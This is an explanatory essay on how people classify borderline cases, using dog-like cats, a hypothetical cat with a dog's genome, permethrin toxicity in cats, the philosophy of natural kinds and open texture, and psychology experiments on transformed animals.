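# When a Cat Behaves Like a Dog: Extending Categories to Novel Cases

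## When the tests for being a cat disagree

A category, such as cat, fish or human, groups things that people count as the same sort. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people extend categories to things they had not met before, and engineers now face the same question when they specify what an AI system should count as a member of a category. Suppose a cat fetches a ball, follows its owner from room to room, walks on a lead and comes to a whistle. The family calls it their other dog and takes it to the park with the spaniel. If pressed, everyone in the house would still say it is a cat, but their reason is less clear, because there are several tests for being a cat and this animal passes only some of them.

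Cats with dog-like habits are not rare. Owners who speak of "dog-like cats" usually mean Abyssinians, Burmese, Maine Coons, Manx or Ragdolls, though cats of no breed can have the same habits. *Making fetch happen* (Delgado, Stella and colleagues, 2024) analysed owners' questionnaires about 8,224 cats and 73,724 dogs. Owners reported that 40.9% of the cats and 77.8% of the dogs fetched at least sometimes. The owners chose to take part, so the figures may be off for pets in general, but taken at face value they make fetching poor evidence of species. If an unseen pet is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, learning that it fetches raises the probability that it is a dog from 50% to only about 66% (77.8 / (77.8 + 40.9)).

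The cats don't seem to be copying dogs, either. Delgado and colleagues found that cats in homes with dogs were less likely to fetch than other cats. In *Fetching felines*, Forman, Renner and Leavens (2023) surveyed 924 owners of 1,154 fetching cats, and 94.4% of those owners said the habit had appeared without explicit training. Delgado and colleagues also found that fetching was associated with playfulness in cats and with general trainability in dogs. They think it likely that people selected dogs for retrieving, probably for hunting, but find that harder to argue for cats. So "behaves like a dog" is already a loose description, because the cat does something that many dogs do but perhaps for other reasons.

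### Five criteria and why they agree

A criterion is a feature that people use to decide whether something belongs to a category. People classify animals mainly by five criteria. Descent is who the animal's ancestors were. Genome is the DNA in its cells. Anatomy is the structure of its body, including its internal organs. Behaviour is what the animal does, and social role is the place people give it, such as pet, ratter, guard or hunting companion.

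The five tests agree for nearly every animal people meet because they are causally linked. Cats mate with cats and pass on cat DNA, which directs the growth of a cat's body and brain. These make some behaviour easy and some hard, and people give the resulting animal a social role. The links get weaker along the way. Descent almost completely determines the genome, but upbringing strongly affects behaviour, and social role depends at least as much on people as on the cat. Lynch and Kelty, in *Niche Expansion and the Natural History of Human-Cat Kinship*, list cats on ships, in barns, as familiars to witches and as therapy animals. One would expect an otherwise ordinary cat to differ from other cats first in behaviour and role, as the dog-like cat does.

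As long as the criteria agree, nobody has to choose among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry says that people leave criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision. Its example is personal identity. "The same person" might mean the same body or the same memories, and past usage fits both because nobody has met a case in which the two diverge. The philosopher John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake with each other's memories, and concluded that they had switched bodies. Materialists answer that they have switched psychologies. The twentieth-century American philosopher W. V. O. Quine was suspicious of such thought experiments because either answer is compatible with everything people had said before. Similarly, a woman who has used "cat" correctly for fifty years may never have had to find out whether she meant an animal born of cats or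 an animal built like one.

### What might hold the category together

A natural kind is a category that people take to reflect structure in the world and not only human convention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts dogs with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Round green things have nothing else in common, so learning something new about the apple doesn't help anyone predict what the tennis ball is like. But a girl who learns that her cat has a third eyelid can rightly expect the neighbour's cat to have one too.

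An essence is a property, or set of properties, that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* entry defines an essence as both necessary and sufficient for membership in the kind. The usual candidate for water is its chemical structure. For dogs, it is a certain genotype or a certain line of descent, and we have to choose between these because an animal could in principle have one without the other. Many philosophers of science doubt that more than a few natural kinds have essences in this strict sense.

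The American philosopher Richard Boyd offered an alternative in the late 1980s. He argued that a natural kind is a property cluster, a set of features that occur together because shared causes keep them together. None of the features is strictly required, so a hairless cat with three legs and no interest in mice is still a cat. This explains well why the five criteria usually agree, but it helps less when they disagree, because it doesn't give them fixed weights. Anyone who uses the shared causes to decide such cases has moved some way back towards using descent as the test.

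A prototype is a best or most typical example of a category, and on prototype accounts people judge membership by similarity to it. The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis argued for a similar view in 1975, treating similarity as a matter of degree. A tabby asleep on a radiator is close to the prototype of a cat, and a cat on a lead with a ball in its mouth is further from it. Most children learn the word "cat" by ostensive definition, from someone who points at examples, seldom odd ones, and trusts them to generalise.

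### A blurred boundary is a different problem from a conflict

Many words have blurred boundaries. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, one grain does not, and no single grain seems to make the difference. A man 180 centimetres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. In both examples everyone agrees on what to measure, and the only question is where to draw the line.

The dog-like cat raises a different difficulty. It is entirely a cat in its ancestry and doglike in some of its habits, rather than halfway along a scale from cat to dog. People could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether to call it a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, a two-headed man who loses one head. Whether this counts as decapitation depends on whether "decapitate" means to remove a head or to leave someone headless, and examining the man more closely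 would not settle the question.

Philosophers often treat both difficulties as kinds of vagueness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on vagueness distinguishes setting a threshold from choosing and weighing features. William Alston called the second problem multidimensional vagueness, and Arthur Burks called it combination vagueness. The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Moving the cut-off for "tall" from 185 to 186 centimetres changes the verdict on a few people near the line, so a committee can pick a number and do little harm. Switching the test for "cat" from genome to behaviour changes the verdict on every cat that acts like a dog, including ones that nobody had thought doubtful. Anyone who makes that switch needs a reason to prefer one test over the other. A longer definition would not permanently remove that need, because no definition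 of an empirical word settles every possible case in advance. Friedrich Waismann called this open texture.

People can also give up too early. We can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the end of its rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. The philosopher Israel Scheffler thought that appeals to meaning should never close an inquiry. For most purposes, we can also settle whether the dog-like cat is a cat, since a look at its teeth or a DNA test will satisfy nearly everybody, including the family. To find a case that these tests can't settle, we have to imagine an animal for which the deeper criteria also conflict.

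### Three animals under three rules

Suppose a laboratory replaces the DNA in every cell of an adult cat with a dog's, leaving the cat's body unchanged at first. Nobody can do this, and a real animal would probably not survive it, but the description is clear enough for us to fill in a row of the table.

| Animal | Descent | Genome | Anatomy | Behaviour | Social role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
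| Dog-like cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| Cat's body with a dog's genome | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat |

Three possible rules for classifying the case in each row are to go by the genome, to go by the majority of the criteria, or to use whichever criterion matters for the person's purpose in asking. The third rule's verdict can change with the question, so it has two columns here, one for flea treatment and one for a park rule that requires dogs to be on leads.

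| Animal | Genome decides | Most criteria decide | Purpose: flea treatment | Purpose: leads in the park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat | cat, 5 to 0 | cat | cat |
| Dog-like cat | cat | cat, 3 to 2 | cat | dog |
| Cat's body with a dog's genome | dog | cat, 4 to 1 | unknown, so treat as a cat | cat |

The rules always give the same answer for an ordinary cat, so everyday cases don't show which rule people follow. For the dog-like cat, the genome rule and the majority rule give the same answer, and the purpose rule gives a different one only in the park. Only the genome rule classifies the laboratory animal as a dog.

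The result of the majority rule depends on how someone drew up the list of criteria. Descent and genome are nearly the same evidence counted twice, and merging them into a single criterion of ancestry leaves the dog-like cat level, two against two. Splitting behaviour into fetching, following and walking on a lead makes "dog" win. Because many cats fetch, a zoologist might well enter "cat" under behaviour instead of "dog", which would make the score four to one for "cat". Most of the problem is deciding what counts as one criterion, and somebody has to settle that before counting can work.

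The genome rule avoids this problem. It is simple, a laboratory can apply it, and it gives the expected answer for every cat that has ever lived. But under this rule the laboratory animal has become a dog, even though it was born of a cat and its family can see no change in it since yesterday. Some people will accept that result. The rule also assumes that animals we name differently have clearly different genomes, yet Lynch and Kelty describe domestic cats as almost indistinguishable, genetically and biologically, from wildcats. They write that the International Union for Conservation of Nature nevertheless treats the domestic cat as a distinct species, because otherwise there would be no basis for protecting wildcats.

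One objection to the purpose rule is that the dog-like cat is a cat in the park as much as at the vet's, and the purpose determines only whether its being a cat matters. This seems right for the dog-like cat, and putting it that way loses nothing practical, since the park-keeper can say "it's a cat, but the reason for the lead rule applies to it". The objection is weaker for the laboratory animal, because the objector has to name the criterion that makes it really a cat or really a dog, and past usage does not supply one.

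### What the flea treatment depends on

Permethrin is an insecticide common in the spot-on flea products that owners drip onto a dog's neck from a pipette. The UK's Veterinary Medicines Directorate states in its leaflet *Permethrin* that these products are safe for dogs when owners follow the label, but that high concentrations, such as those above 50%, can be extremely poisonous to cats. Even a small part of a dog's pipette can kill a cat. *Treatment of Permethrin Toxicosis in Cats by Intravenous Lipid Emulsion* estimates that one millilitre of a 45% solution on the skin of a four- to five-kilogram cat could threaten its life. The Directorate also lists low-concentration permethrin products that are safe on cats.

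The difference between the species lies largely in the liver. Mammals get rid of many drugs by glucuronidation, in which enzymes attach glucuronic acid to the drug, making it harmless, soluble in water and easy to excrete. Domestic cats are the best-known example of a species that essentially lacks this pathway for drugs, according to *Evolution of a Major Drug Metabolizing Enzyme Defect in the Domestic Cat*, and the defect makes them extremely sensitive to aspirin and paracetamol. Dogs also break permethrin down quickly, whereas cats, as the review *Systemically and cutaneously distributed ectoparasiticides* explains, lack the enzyme glucuronyl transferase. Dogs and cats both belong to the order Carnivora, but their lineages split long ago, and a cat inherits its liver chemistry with its genome. A cat that likes to fetch is therefore in as much danger from these drugs as any other cat.

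Such mistakes still happen, though they are rare relative to sales. The Directorate received 24 reports of affected cats in 2013, one for every 135,000 dog doses sold, though such reports presumably miss some cases. *The Biology and Ecology of Cat Fleas and Advancements in Their Pest Management* reports 750 permethrin spot-on poisonings in Australia over two years, all but one involving a product labelled for dogs only. In a Portuguese study, *Epidemiological and molecular characterisation of flea infestations in dogs and cats*, owners still reported using permethrin on cats, which the study attributes to probable confusion between products with similar names and packaging. In October 2026 the Spanish vet Manuel Manzano repeated the warning in El Español's *Manuel Manzano, veterinario* (2026).

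These are mix-ups over products, and none of them shows an owner misled by a cat's behaviour. But bad advice has also done harm. In the intravenous lipid case series, some of the poisoned cats lived in a colony for which a seller had wrongly recommended the dog product. An AI assistant that gives pet advice could make the same mistake for a different reason. Suppose it keeps a record of the household's animals and has listed a dog-like cat as a dog because the owner writes about fetch, leads and trips to the park. When the owner asks how to treat fleas, the assistant recommends a dog spot-on at the right dose for a small dog. This could poison the cat, because its ability to tolerate the product depends on its liver, not its behaviour.

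For a rule about noise or leads, behavior matters more than biology. If a park requires leads because loose dogs rush at joggers and chase ducks, the reason for the rule also applies to a cat that does the same. A landlord who bans dogs because they bark has similar grounds to care about a cat that howls all night, and fewer grounds to care about a silent dog. The cat's owner may protest that the sign mentioned only dogs, and the protest has some merit, because people need to know in advance which rules cover them. This uncertainty is a drawback of applying rules by their purpose, which the genome rule avoids.

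Behaviour can matter even to the flea question, but in the opposite direction from the one the assistant assumed. A cat can absorb permethrin by licking a newly treated dog or sleeping against it before the product has dried, and El Español recommends keeping the two apart for 12 to 24 hours. A cat that lives as one of the dogs is therefore more exposed than an aloof one. So the purpose rule does not supply a single fixed criterion for each question. An adviser has to know how the harm happens to tell which features are relevant, and one who had never heard of the enzyme could follow the rule sincerely and still poison the cat.

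Nobody knows whether the laboratory animal can clear permethrin. Its liver grew under a cat's genome and now contains a dog's, but it might not start making the missing enzyme, or might not make it soon enough. Deciding whether to use the dog flea product requires comparing the two possible mistakes, whether we call the animal a cat or a dog. Let *p* be the probability that the animal cannot clear permethrin, *D* the harm of killing it and *C* the inconvenience of needlessly choosing another flea product. Using the dog product makes sense only if *pD* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* must be below *C*/(*C* + *D*). If the death is a thousand times worse than the inconvenience, *p* must be under about one in a thousand.

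The same calculation applies to the assistant. Image classifiers and similar systems usually choose the most probable label, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that where to set the threshold depends partly on what is at stake. An assistant that started from even odds and knew only that a pet fetches would put "dog" at 66% and "cat" at 34%. That might be certain enough to suggest a toy. For permethrin, a 34% chance that the pet is a cat is several hundred times too high, and the assistant should ask what species the animal is before it recommends anything.

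## The gigantic cat and the robot cats: two thought experiments about meaning

A DNA test settles whether a dog-like cat is really a cat because everyone expects the result to agree with what they already know about the animal's parents. In the last century, two philosophers imagined cats that would violate such expectations much more severely, and they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Friedrich Waismann argued that our use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether some possible creatures are cats. Hilary Putnam argued that the word applies to whatever shares the real nature of the cats around us, even if most of what we believe about that nature is false.

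### A cat that passes every test

*Verifiability*, by the Austrian philosopher Waismann, began as a paper for a London symposium in 1945. It attacked a doctrine popular among his former colleagues in Vienna, that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. On that view, someone who understands "there is a cat next door" must know which observations would establish that it is true.

So Waismann imagines going next door to look. He sees a cat, and he could also pat it and get it to purr. But suppose the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or can come back to life in conditions in which normal cats stay dead. Learning the word "cat" has not prepared anyone to say whether a new species has come into being or this is a cat with extraordinary properties.

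Waismann argued that when we define a word, we distinguish the things it covers from the things we might confuse them with, and we stop once the definition meets our needs. Chemists distinguish gold from other metals and from alloys, but they have no rule for a substance that passes every test for gold and also gives off a new sort of radiation, because nobody has found one. A definition therefore limits a concept in some directions and leaves it open in others. Since we can't foresee every condition in which we might use a word, we can't list every circumstance that would make a statement containing it true or false. However many times we touched the animal next door and heard it purr, we couldn't prove conclusively that it was a cat. Waismann's argument requires only that a cat could swell to the size of a house, not that any cat does.

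Waismann called this feature of words open texture, and he thought that most empirical concepts have it, though mathematical ones do not. Margalit's *Open Texture* (1979) attributes it to our inability to envisage all possible states of affairs. That explanation seems insufficient on its own, because a rule can decide cases that its author never imagined. For example, the rule "Nothing over fifty kilograms is a cat" excludes the gigantic cat and anything heavier. But if the animal weighed four kilograms before it grew, the rule does not settle whether it stopped being a cat at fifty kilograms or never was one. Waismann's argument depends on rules having gaps of this kind, as well as on our lack of foresight.

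Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define the idea more exactly in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. This differs from the vagueness of "heap" or "tall". Waismann called a word vague if people use it in a fluctuating way, and he thought more accurate rules could fix this. Jewellers use "gold" consistently, so there is no fluctuation to fix, and nobody knows what kind of case will next raise doubt about whether the word applies.

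Shapiro and Roberts take a real-life example, the word "mother", from a dictionary of philosophy by Simon Blackburn. Adoption and stepmothers aside, people could long assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and brought it up. Then doctors learned to move eggs between women, and past usage did not settle which of them was the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts note that once such a case arises, speakers can deal with it easily enough by deciding it one way or the other, letting the word have two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". So open texture limits what people can specify in advance much more than it limits what they can decide later.

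### Missing facts and missing rules

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The cat story mixes the two. Waismann asks whether he can be absolutely certain, after all the patting and purring, that there is a cat next door, and he also asks what we should call the creature once it has grown. We may be unsure whether there is a cat only because we lack evidence. If a vet finds a tumour that produces excess growth hormone, we learn that the creature is a sick cat and that the meaning of "cat" was not incomplete. We learn something about meaning from the case only if we know every relevant fact and still can't say whether the creature is a cat.

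Ben-Yami also objects, among other things, that Waismann seems to think only definitions draw boundaries, and he prefers the treatment by Ludwig Wittgenstein, from whose work Waismann derived a key example. The criticism about knowledge seems fair as applied to the 1945 paper, but it does less damage to the idea. Shapiro and Roberts leave observers out of their definition and advise against putting much weight on Waismann's talk of verification. The criticism does weaken his choice of example. Many people would probably call a giant creature born of cats an enormous cat, and they might say the same of one that came back from the dead. The laboratory animal with a cat's body and a dog's genome is a better example, because we can stipulate all the facts about it and still have to choose what to call it.

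The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term into law. He imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart described a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which a judge has to decide because the wording doesn't settle them. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this open texture and credited Waismann in an endnote.

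Scholars disagree about whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, treats the difference as one of degree, with Hart's everyday examples at one end of a range and Waismann's bizarre ones at the other. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they were writing about different phenomena and attributes much of the confusion to translation. The German term, *Porosität der Begriffe*, means "porosity of concepts", and the English phrase leaves out the word "concepts", which makes it easy to apply to law in general. Thornton seems to be right about the examples. Whoever drafted the park rule could have thought of roller skates and added them to the sign, but could not have added a case that nobody had thought of.

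### Cats controlled from Mars

Putnam, an American philosopher, published "It Ain't Necessarily So" in 1962. It is mainly about statements that seem impossible to revise until somebody produces a rival theory, as happened with parts of Euclid's geometry, and it uses cats as a smaller example. Many philosophers regarded "all cats are animals" as analytic, meaning true solely because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* traces the term to Immanuel Kant, who held that the subject of an analytic judgment already contains the predicate. If "cat" contains "animal" in this way, no discovery could show that cats are not animals.

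Putnam imagined discovering that every cat there has ever been was a machine that someone on Mars controlled through a tiny radio receiver in its head. He thought we would then go on calling these things cats but stop calling them animals.

He reasons that people learned "cat" from the creatures in their homes and have used it ever since to talk about those creatures. The investigators find the radio receivers in those same creatures, so they would naturally report that cats are robots. "There are no cats" would report a different discovery, such as that we had all been hallucinating. We can describe the Martian discovery without contradicting ourselves, so the claim that cats are animals must belong to a theory about cats rather than to the meaning of "cat". That theory is extremely well supported, but in the story it is false.

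The linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz replied that Putnam had misdescribed his own case. Katz thought we would discover that there are no cats, and that anyone who said "cats are robots" would be speaking loosely, meaning "the things I have been referring to as cats are robots". Putnam answered that this kind of paraphrase would excuse any sentence. He added that in the story the strange thing to say is "there are no cats in the world", not "cats are robots". The family would probably still say, the morning after the announcement, that they have a cat to feed. But Putnam was predicting what people would say, and experiments that put related stories to ordinary people, such as those by Tobia, Newman and Knobe, suggest that people use two sets of criteria.

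### Lemons, samples and the number of robots

Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, argues that no list of properties could define a word like "lemon". If "lemon" meant a fruit with yellow peel, a tart taste and so on, a green lemon that never ripens would not be a lemon, though clearly it is one. Nor does it help to define a lemon as a member of a natural kind whose normal members are yellow and tart. The lemons we know might all be diseased and normal lemons blue, or a gas might get into the atmosphere and change the colour of every lemon on Earth. In either case, they would still be lemons.

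Putnam then tried a longer definition, which also let in any kind whose normal members once had these features or were once believed to have them. He called this definition slightly crazy and showed that it fails too. If people long ago had known only a few freak oranges that looked and tasted exactly like lemons, and had taken them for normal, every orange today would count as a lemon, because people once believed that normal members of its kind were yellow and tart. Putnam then gave up on definition and proposed recording only that "lemon" is a natural-kind word and that people associate it with yellow peel, a tart taste and the like.

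Putnam later gave a fuller account of what settles membership in a category, based on samples rather than associated features. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" assumes that the liquid in it is the same as most of what people around her call water, and she means the word to cover anything that is the same liquid. Scientists may take centuries to find out what makes two liquids the same. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold something that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid is not water, and that it was not water in 1750 either, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart.

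A speaker doesn't need to know the test to use the word. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms by "elm" because he relied on people who could tell the two apart. Similarly, the owner of a dog-like cat can use "cat" correctly without knowing what a genome is.

The number of robots matters because the sample must match *most* of what people call by the name. If one cat in a thousand had a Martian receiver in its head, we would say that a few robots had been passing for cats. We would not say that some cats are robots, or at least we would correct ourselves, because the creatures that gave the word its use were nearly all animals. If half of all cats had receivers, the closest real parallel might be jade. People gave that name to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ chemically but have much the same texture, and they now count both as jade. Perhaps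 we would come to speak of two kinds of cat.

Putnam did not say how large the proportion of fakes must be before they count as a second kind, and he probably could not have. Timing raises a similar difficulty. If the Martians had replaced all the real cats last week, most of us would say that there were no cats left. If they had done it three centuries ago, everyone alive would have learned the word from robots, and "cats are robots" would start to sound right again. Putnam's theory therefore still leaves some of the indecision that Waismann described.

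### Kripke's tigers and demons

The American philosopher Saul Kripke reached similar conclusions independently. In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, he considered a dictionary's description of the tiger as a large, four-footed, tawny-yellow cat with dark stripes. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. Kripke also supposed that tigers had never had four legs and that an optical illusion had misled everyone who counted. Discovering this would teach us something surprising about tigers. If explorers found an animal that looked exactly as described but was a reptile inside, it would not be a tiger. So the listed features are neither necessary nor sufficient for being a tiger.

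Kripke also took up Putnam's example and considered the possibility that cats are demons. He agreed that we could have discovered this, just as we could have discovered that they were robots. But he held that since cats are in fact animals, they could not have been anything else. If a possible world had little demons with whiskers and tails that sat on people's doorsteps and brought bad luck, he would describe it as a world with demons in the shape of cats, and possibly no cats at all, rather than a world in which cats are demons. Kripke called a term rigid if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe, and he thought words for natural kinds are rigid.

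The dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) points out that cats might turn out to be robots even if they are necessarily animals, provided "might" concerns what we know. But it also raises the puzzle of how this can be possible as far as we know, when we know that cats are not robots. Kripke usually handled such cases by saying that someone could have had all the evidence we had before investigating, including the purring and the fur, and yet have been looking at robots. That person would have been right to say "cats are robots". This makes sense of "could have turned out" without implying that any actual cat might have been a machine. It is less clear whether it accounts for everything people mean by the phrase.

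### Which kind the sample picks out

The view that Putnam and Kripke share depends on samples, but a sample belongs to many kinds at once. A father points at Tibbles and tells his daughter "that's a cat". Tibbles is a tabby, a domestic cat, a member of the cat family, a mammal and an animal. Each of these kinds arguably has an underlying nature, so "whatever has the same nature as this" could mean domestic cats, the whole cat family including lions, or even all mammals, including the father. The daughter might also take "cat" to be Tibbles's name.

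More samples help. A Siamese and a ginger tom rule out "tabby", and "no, that's a dog" rules out "mammal". But examples rule out only the groupings that someone has thought to contrast. A child taught with house cats, dogs and cows can't tell from those examples whether a lynx is a cat, and English speakers use the word in both a narrow and a wide sense.

Another reply is that pointing never works alone. Putnam supposed that a teacher says, or takes for granted, something like "this *animal* is a tiger" or "this *liquid* is water", and the extra word tells the learner what sort of sameness to look for. This keeps the child from thinking that "water" means the glass. But if the father meant "this *animal* is a cat" and Tibbles is a machine, he assumed something false when he taught the word. Putnam said that in such cases a speaker would fall back on other conditions, but he did not specify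 them. Presumably the father would say that he had meant this sort of *thing*, whatever it was. That seems reasonable, though nobody would have thought to state this condition before discovering the Martians.

Another reply is that the relevant kind is the one whose nature explains the features people care about in the samples. This may well be right, and Putnam himself accepted that which properties count as important depends on our interests. He even allowed that whether tiger-like creatures with a silicon chemistry are tigers would depend on the context. But on this reply, an underlying nature does not by itself fix what a word refers to. Which nature counts depends on people's interests, and people with different interests could pick out different natures.

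### Whether cats have an essence to find

Putnam supposed that the essential nature of lemons lay in their chromosomes. This picture fits gold well, since every gold atom has 79 protons and no atom of any other element does. But members of a species differ genetically, mutation adds new differences in each generation, and there is no sharp boundary between a population and its ancestors. Many biologists and philosophers of biology therefore doubt that any stretch of DNA belongs to all cats and only to cats. If "cat" refers to whatever shares the hidden essence of our samples, and there is no such essence, the word may not refer to anything.

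One reply puts the essence in ancestry, so that a cat is anything belonging to a certain branch of the tree of life, whatever its genes. This fits several biological definitions of species, and it still implies that a reptile that looks like a tiger is not a tiger. But it also implies that a molecule-for-molecule copy of Tibbles on Twin Earth, with no ancestors here, would not be a cat. Others turn to Boyd's property clusters, which need no essence. Putnam himself replied that a kind need not have a hidden structure. If the samples turn out to have nothing deeper in common, superficial features determine membership.

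These replies defend the word but weaken the claim that science will settle every hard case. Shapiro and Roberts report a received view that words like "gold" do not have open texture, because speakers leave the boundaries to future scientists. They neither endorse nor reject the metaphysics behind this view, but they point out that biologists study creatures on this planet, or at least creatures with similar evolutionary histories, and not every creature a philosopher might describe. A zoologist can tell us a great deal about the laboratory animal's DNA and its parents, but that does not mean zoology has a rule for choosing between them.

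The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie raises a deeper objection about the evidence for the theory. Kripke and Putnam rely heavily on intuitions, such as that the demons would not be cats. Leslie notes that preschool children have similar intuitions. Psychologists attribute these to psychological essentialism, a tendency to believe that members of a category share some hidden quality that makes them what they are. People believe this whether or not the quality exists, and they believe it even of groups such as castes, which are products of history. Leslie concludes that we would have the intuitions even if natural kinds had no essences, so the intuitions give us little reason to think that essences exist.

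One answer is that a belief can begin in childhood and still be true. Small children also believe that a ball goes on existing when it rolls behind the sofa. But we have plenty of other evidence about balls, and Leslie can reply that the evidence from biology points away from essences of the required kind. Putnam's defenders have a better answer, which is to separate the claim that cats have an essence from the claim that people use "cat" for whatever has the same nature as the cats they know. The feelings of four-year-olds, or of philosophers, prove very little about whether cats have an essence. But the second claim is about usage, so speakers' habits are exactly the right evidence for it, even if those habits are childish.

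Putnam also had an argument that relied less on intuition. When a modern chemist says that Archimedes would have been wrong to call some yellow alloy gold, she assumes that they both mean the same metal and that she knows more about it. Scientists constantly treat later theories as better descriptions of the things that earlier theories described. That would make little sense if each generation's tests gave a word like "gold" a new meaning. This supports the view that people can refer to a thing before they have worked out its nature. It gives less support to the idea that every such thing has one hidden property that settles all cases, which is the idea that is hard to defend for animals.

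### What becomes of the dog-like cat

On Waismann's view, established usage already covers the dog-like cat, since owners have long known cats that fetch and have kept calling them cats. On Hart's approach, it is also not a dog, though whether a court should read a rule about dogs more widely than its words remains open. Putnam would count fetching among the things people associate with dogs. A cat that fetches is still a cat, just as a lemon that stays green is still a lemon, and if every cat started fetching, we would change our beliefs about cats and keep the word. Kripke would add that this animal could not have been a dog, because a spaniel that slept in the same basket and chased the same ball would have been a different animal. Leslie's argument is also consistent with calling it a cat, since its parents, DNA and anatomy all support that. She would only deny that the family's sense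 of some inner catness adds anything to that evidence.

These philosophers would treat the laboratory animal differently. Waismann could say that the meaning of the word doesn't yet settle whether it applies to the animal, and that we are free to decide. Putnam and Kripke would tell us to look for the animal's underlying nature, but its ancestry and genome conflict, and more laboratory work would not settle which should count. Some readers will still feel sure that the animal is *really* a cat or *really* a dog, but Leslie advises us not to trust that feeling.

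## Transformed animals and modified salmon: how people classify them

Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured people's sense that an animal is *really* a cat or *really* a dog. They change some of an animal's features, usually in a story, and ask people what the animal is now. Most of these experiments bear on the hypothesis of psychological essentialism, particularly on whether people classify animals by the hidden essences they believe the animals have.

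The hypothesis doesn't require anyone to know what the essence is. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017) describe concepts such as "tiger" and "elm" as placeholders. An ordinary speaker assumes that tigers share some deep property and leaves it to scientists to identify it. The belief is therefore hard to test by asking people to name the essence. *childhood essentialism* (2025) compares the problem to the search for planets around other stars, which astronomers can't see through a telescope but can infer from the effects of gravity. Psychologists infer the belief from which changes people think an animal can go through without becoming another kind of animal.

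### A cat in a dog mask and a horse in stripes

DeVries (1969), in *Constancy of generic identity in the years three to six*, put a dog mask on a live cat in front of children of those ages. The youngest tended to say the cat had become a dog, while the oldest mostly said it was still a cat. A three-year-old may not mean this literally, since a child may also say a friend in a costume is a lion.

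In a 1989 work, the American psychologist Frank Keil used stories about more lasting changes. In one, someone paints stripes on a horse until it looks like a zebra. Younger children tended to accept that it was now a zebra, but older ones said it was still a horse. In another, doctors make a raccoon look like a skunk and give it a sac of something smelly. In a third, someone takes the handle off a coffeepot, seals the spout, cuts a window in the side and fills it with bird food. Even the older children agreed that it had become a bird feeder. The older children seem to have thought that a new shape and a new use can turn one artefact into another, but not one animal into another.

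Keil's stories do not show which inner feature the older children had in mind. Barton and Komatsu, also in 1989, asked people about animals whose chromosomes had been changed. Participants said that a horse with altered chromosomes was no longer a horse, even if it looked like one, and that any animal with horse chromosomes was a horse. By that standard, the laboratory animal with a cat's body and a dog's genome is a dog.

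### The bird that came to look like an insect

Lance Rips, another American psychologist, wanted to know whether people simply put an animal into the category it most resembles. In one of his 1989 stories, contact with toxic waste turns a bird-like creature into something that looks and acts like an insect. It still mates successfully with one of its original kind, and their offspring look like birds.

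Rips asked people whether the changed creature was more typical of a bird or an insect, and which it was more likely to be. On average, they rated it more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. On a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect), the average ratings were about 7.1 for typicality and 4.5 for category membership.

Rips also found the opposite result, using stories in which bird-like creatures called sorps mature naturally into insect-like doons, whose young are sorps. People rated a sorp as more typical of a bird (3.2) but slightly more likely to be an insect (5.8), much as we classify a tadpole by the frog it becomes. If category membership depended only on resemblance, the two ratings should have moved together. Psychologists came to cite Rips's study as standard evidence that judgments of typicality and membership can differ.

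The membership averages are less impressive than the pattern, though, because both 4.5 and 5.8 are close to the middle of the scale, 5.5. An average near the middle could mean that everyone was unsure, or that some people were sure of one answer and some were sure of the other.

### Most people let the animal change kind

James Hampton, Zachary Estes and Sabrina Simmons (2007) wrote sixteen short stories with the same pattern to distinguish these possibilities. In one, an animal looks and acts just like a hummingbird. Then, through toxic contamination or natural development, it acquires transparent wings and a striped body and comes to look and act just like a bee. When it mates, its offspring look and act just like hummingbirds.

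In their first experiment, 32 Princeton undergraduates rated the typicality and membership of some animals before the change and of others after it. For contaminated animals, the average ratings differed in the same direction as in Rips's study, with membership at 4.8 and typicality at 8.5, which was more extreme than his. But the membership average combined two groups of students who disagreed. Twelve consistently said contamination had changed the animal's kind, and the other twenty said it had not.

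The twenty disagreed about natural development. Five followed Rips's pattern and put the young animal in the adult's category. Nine put the adult in the category of its young, and three thought that growing up changed an animal's kind but contamination did not. The other three fitted no single pattern.

The students also wrote down their reasons. One who thought an animal had changed kind explained that "ability to make a web is the key to an animal being a spider". Another, who thought the kind had stayed the same, wrote that "genetics say it's a walrus", because the creature's offspring were walruses. A third thought that a squirrel that had come to look and act like a cat still had some part that told it to be a squirrel. Ten of the twelve students who accepted changes of kind mentioned offspring or the cause of the change at least occasionally, so most of them had considered more than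 looks.

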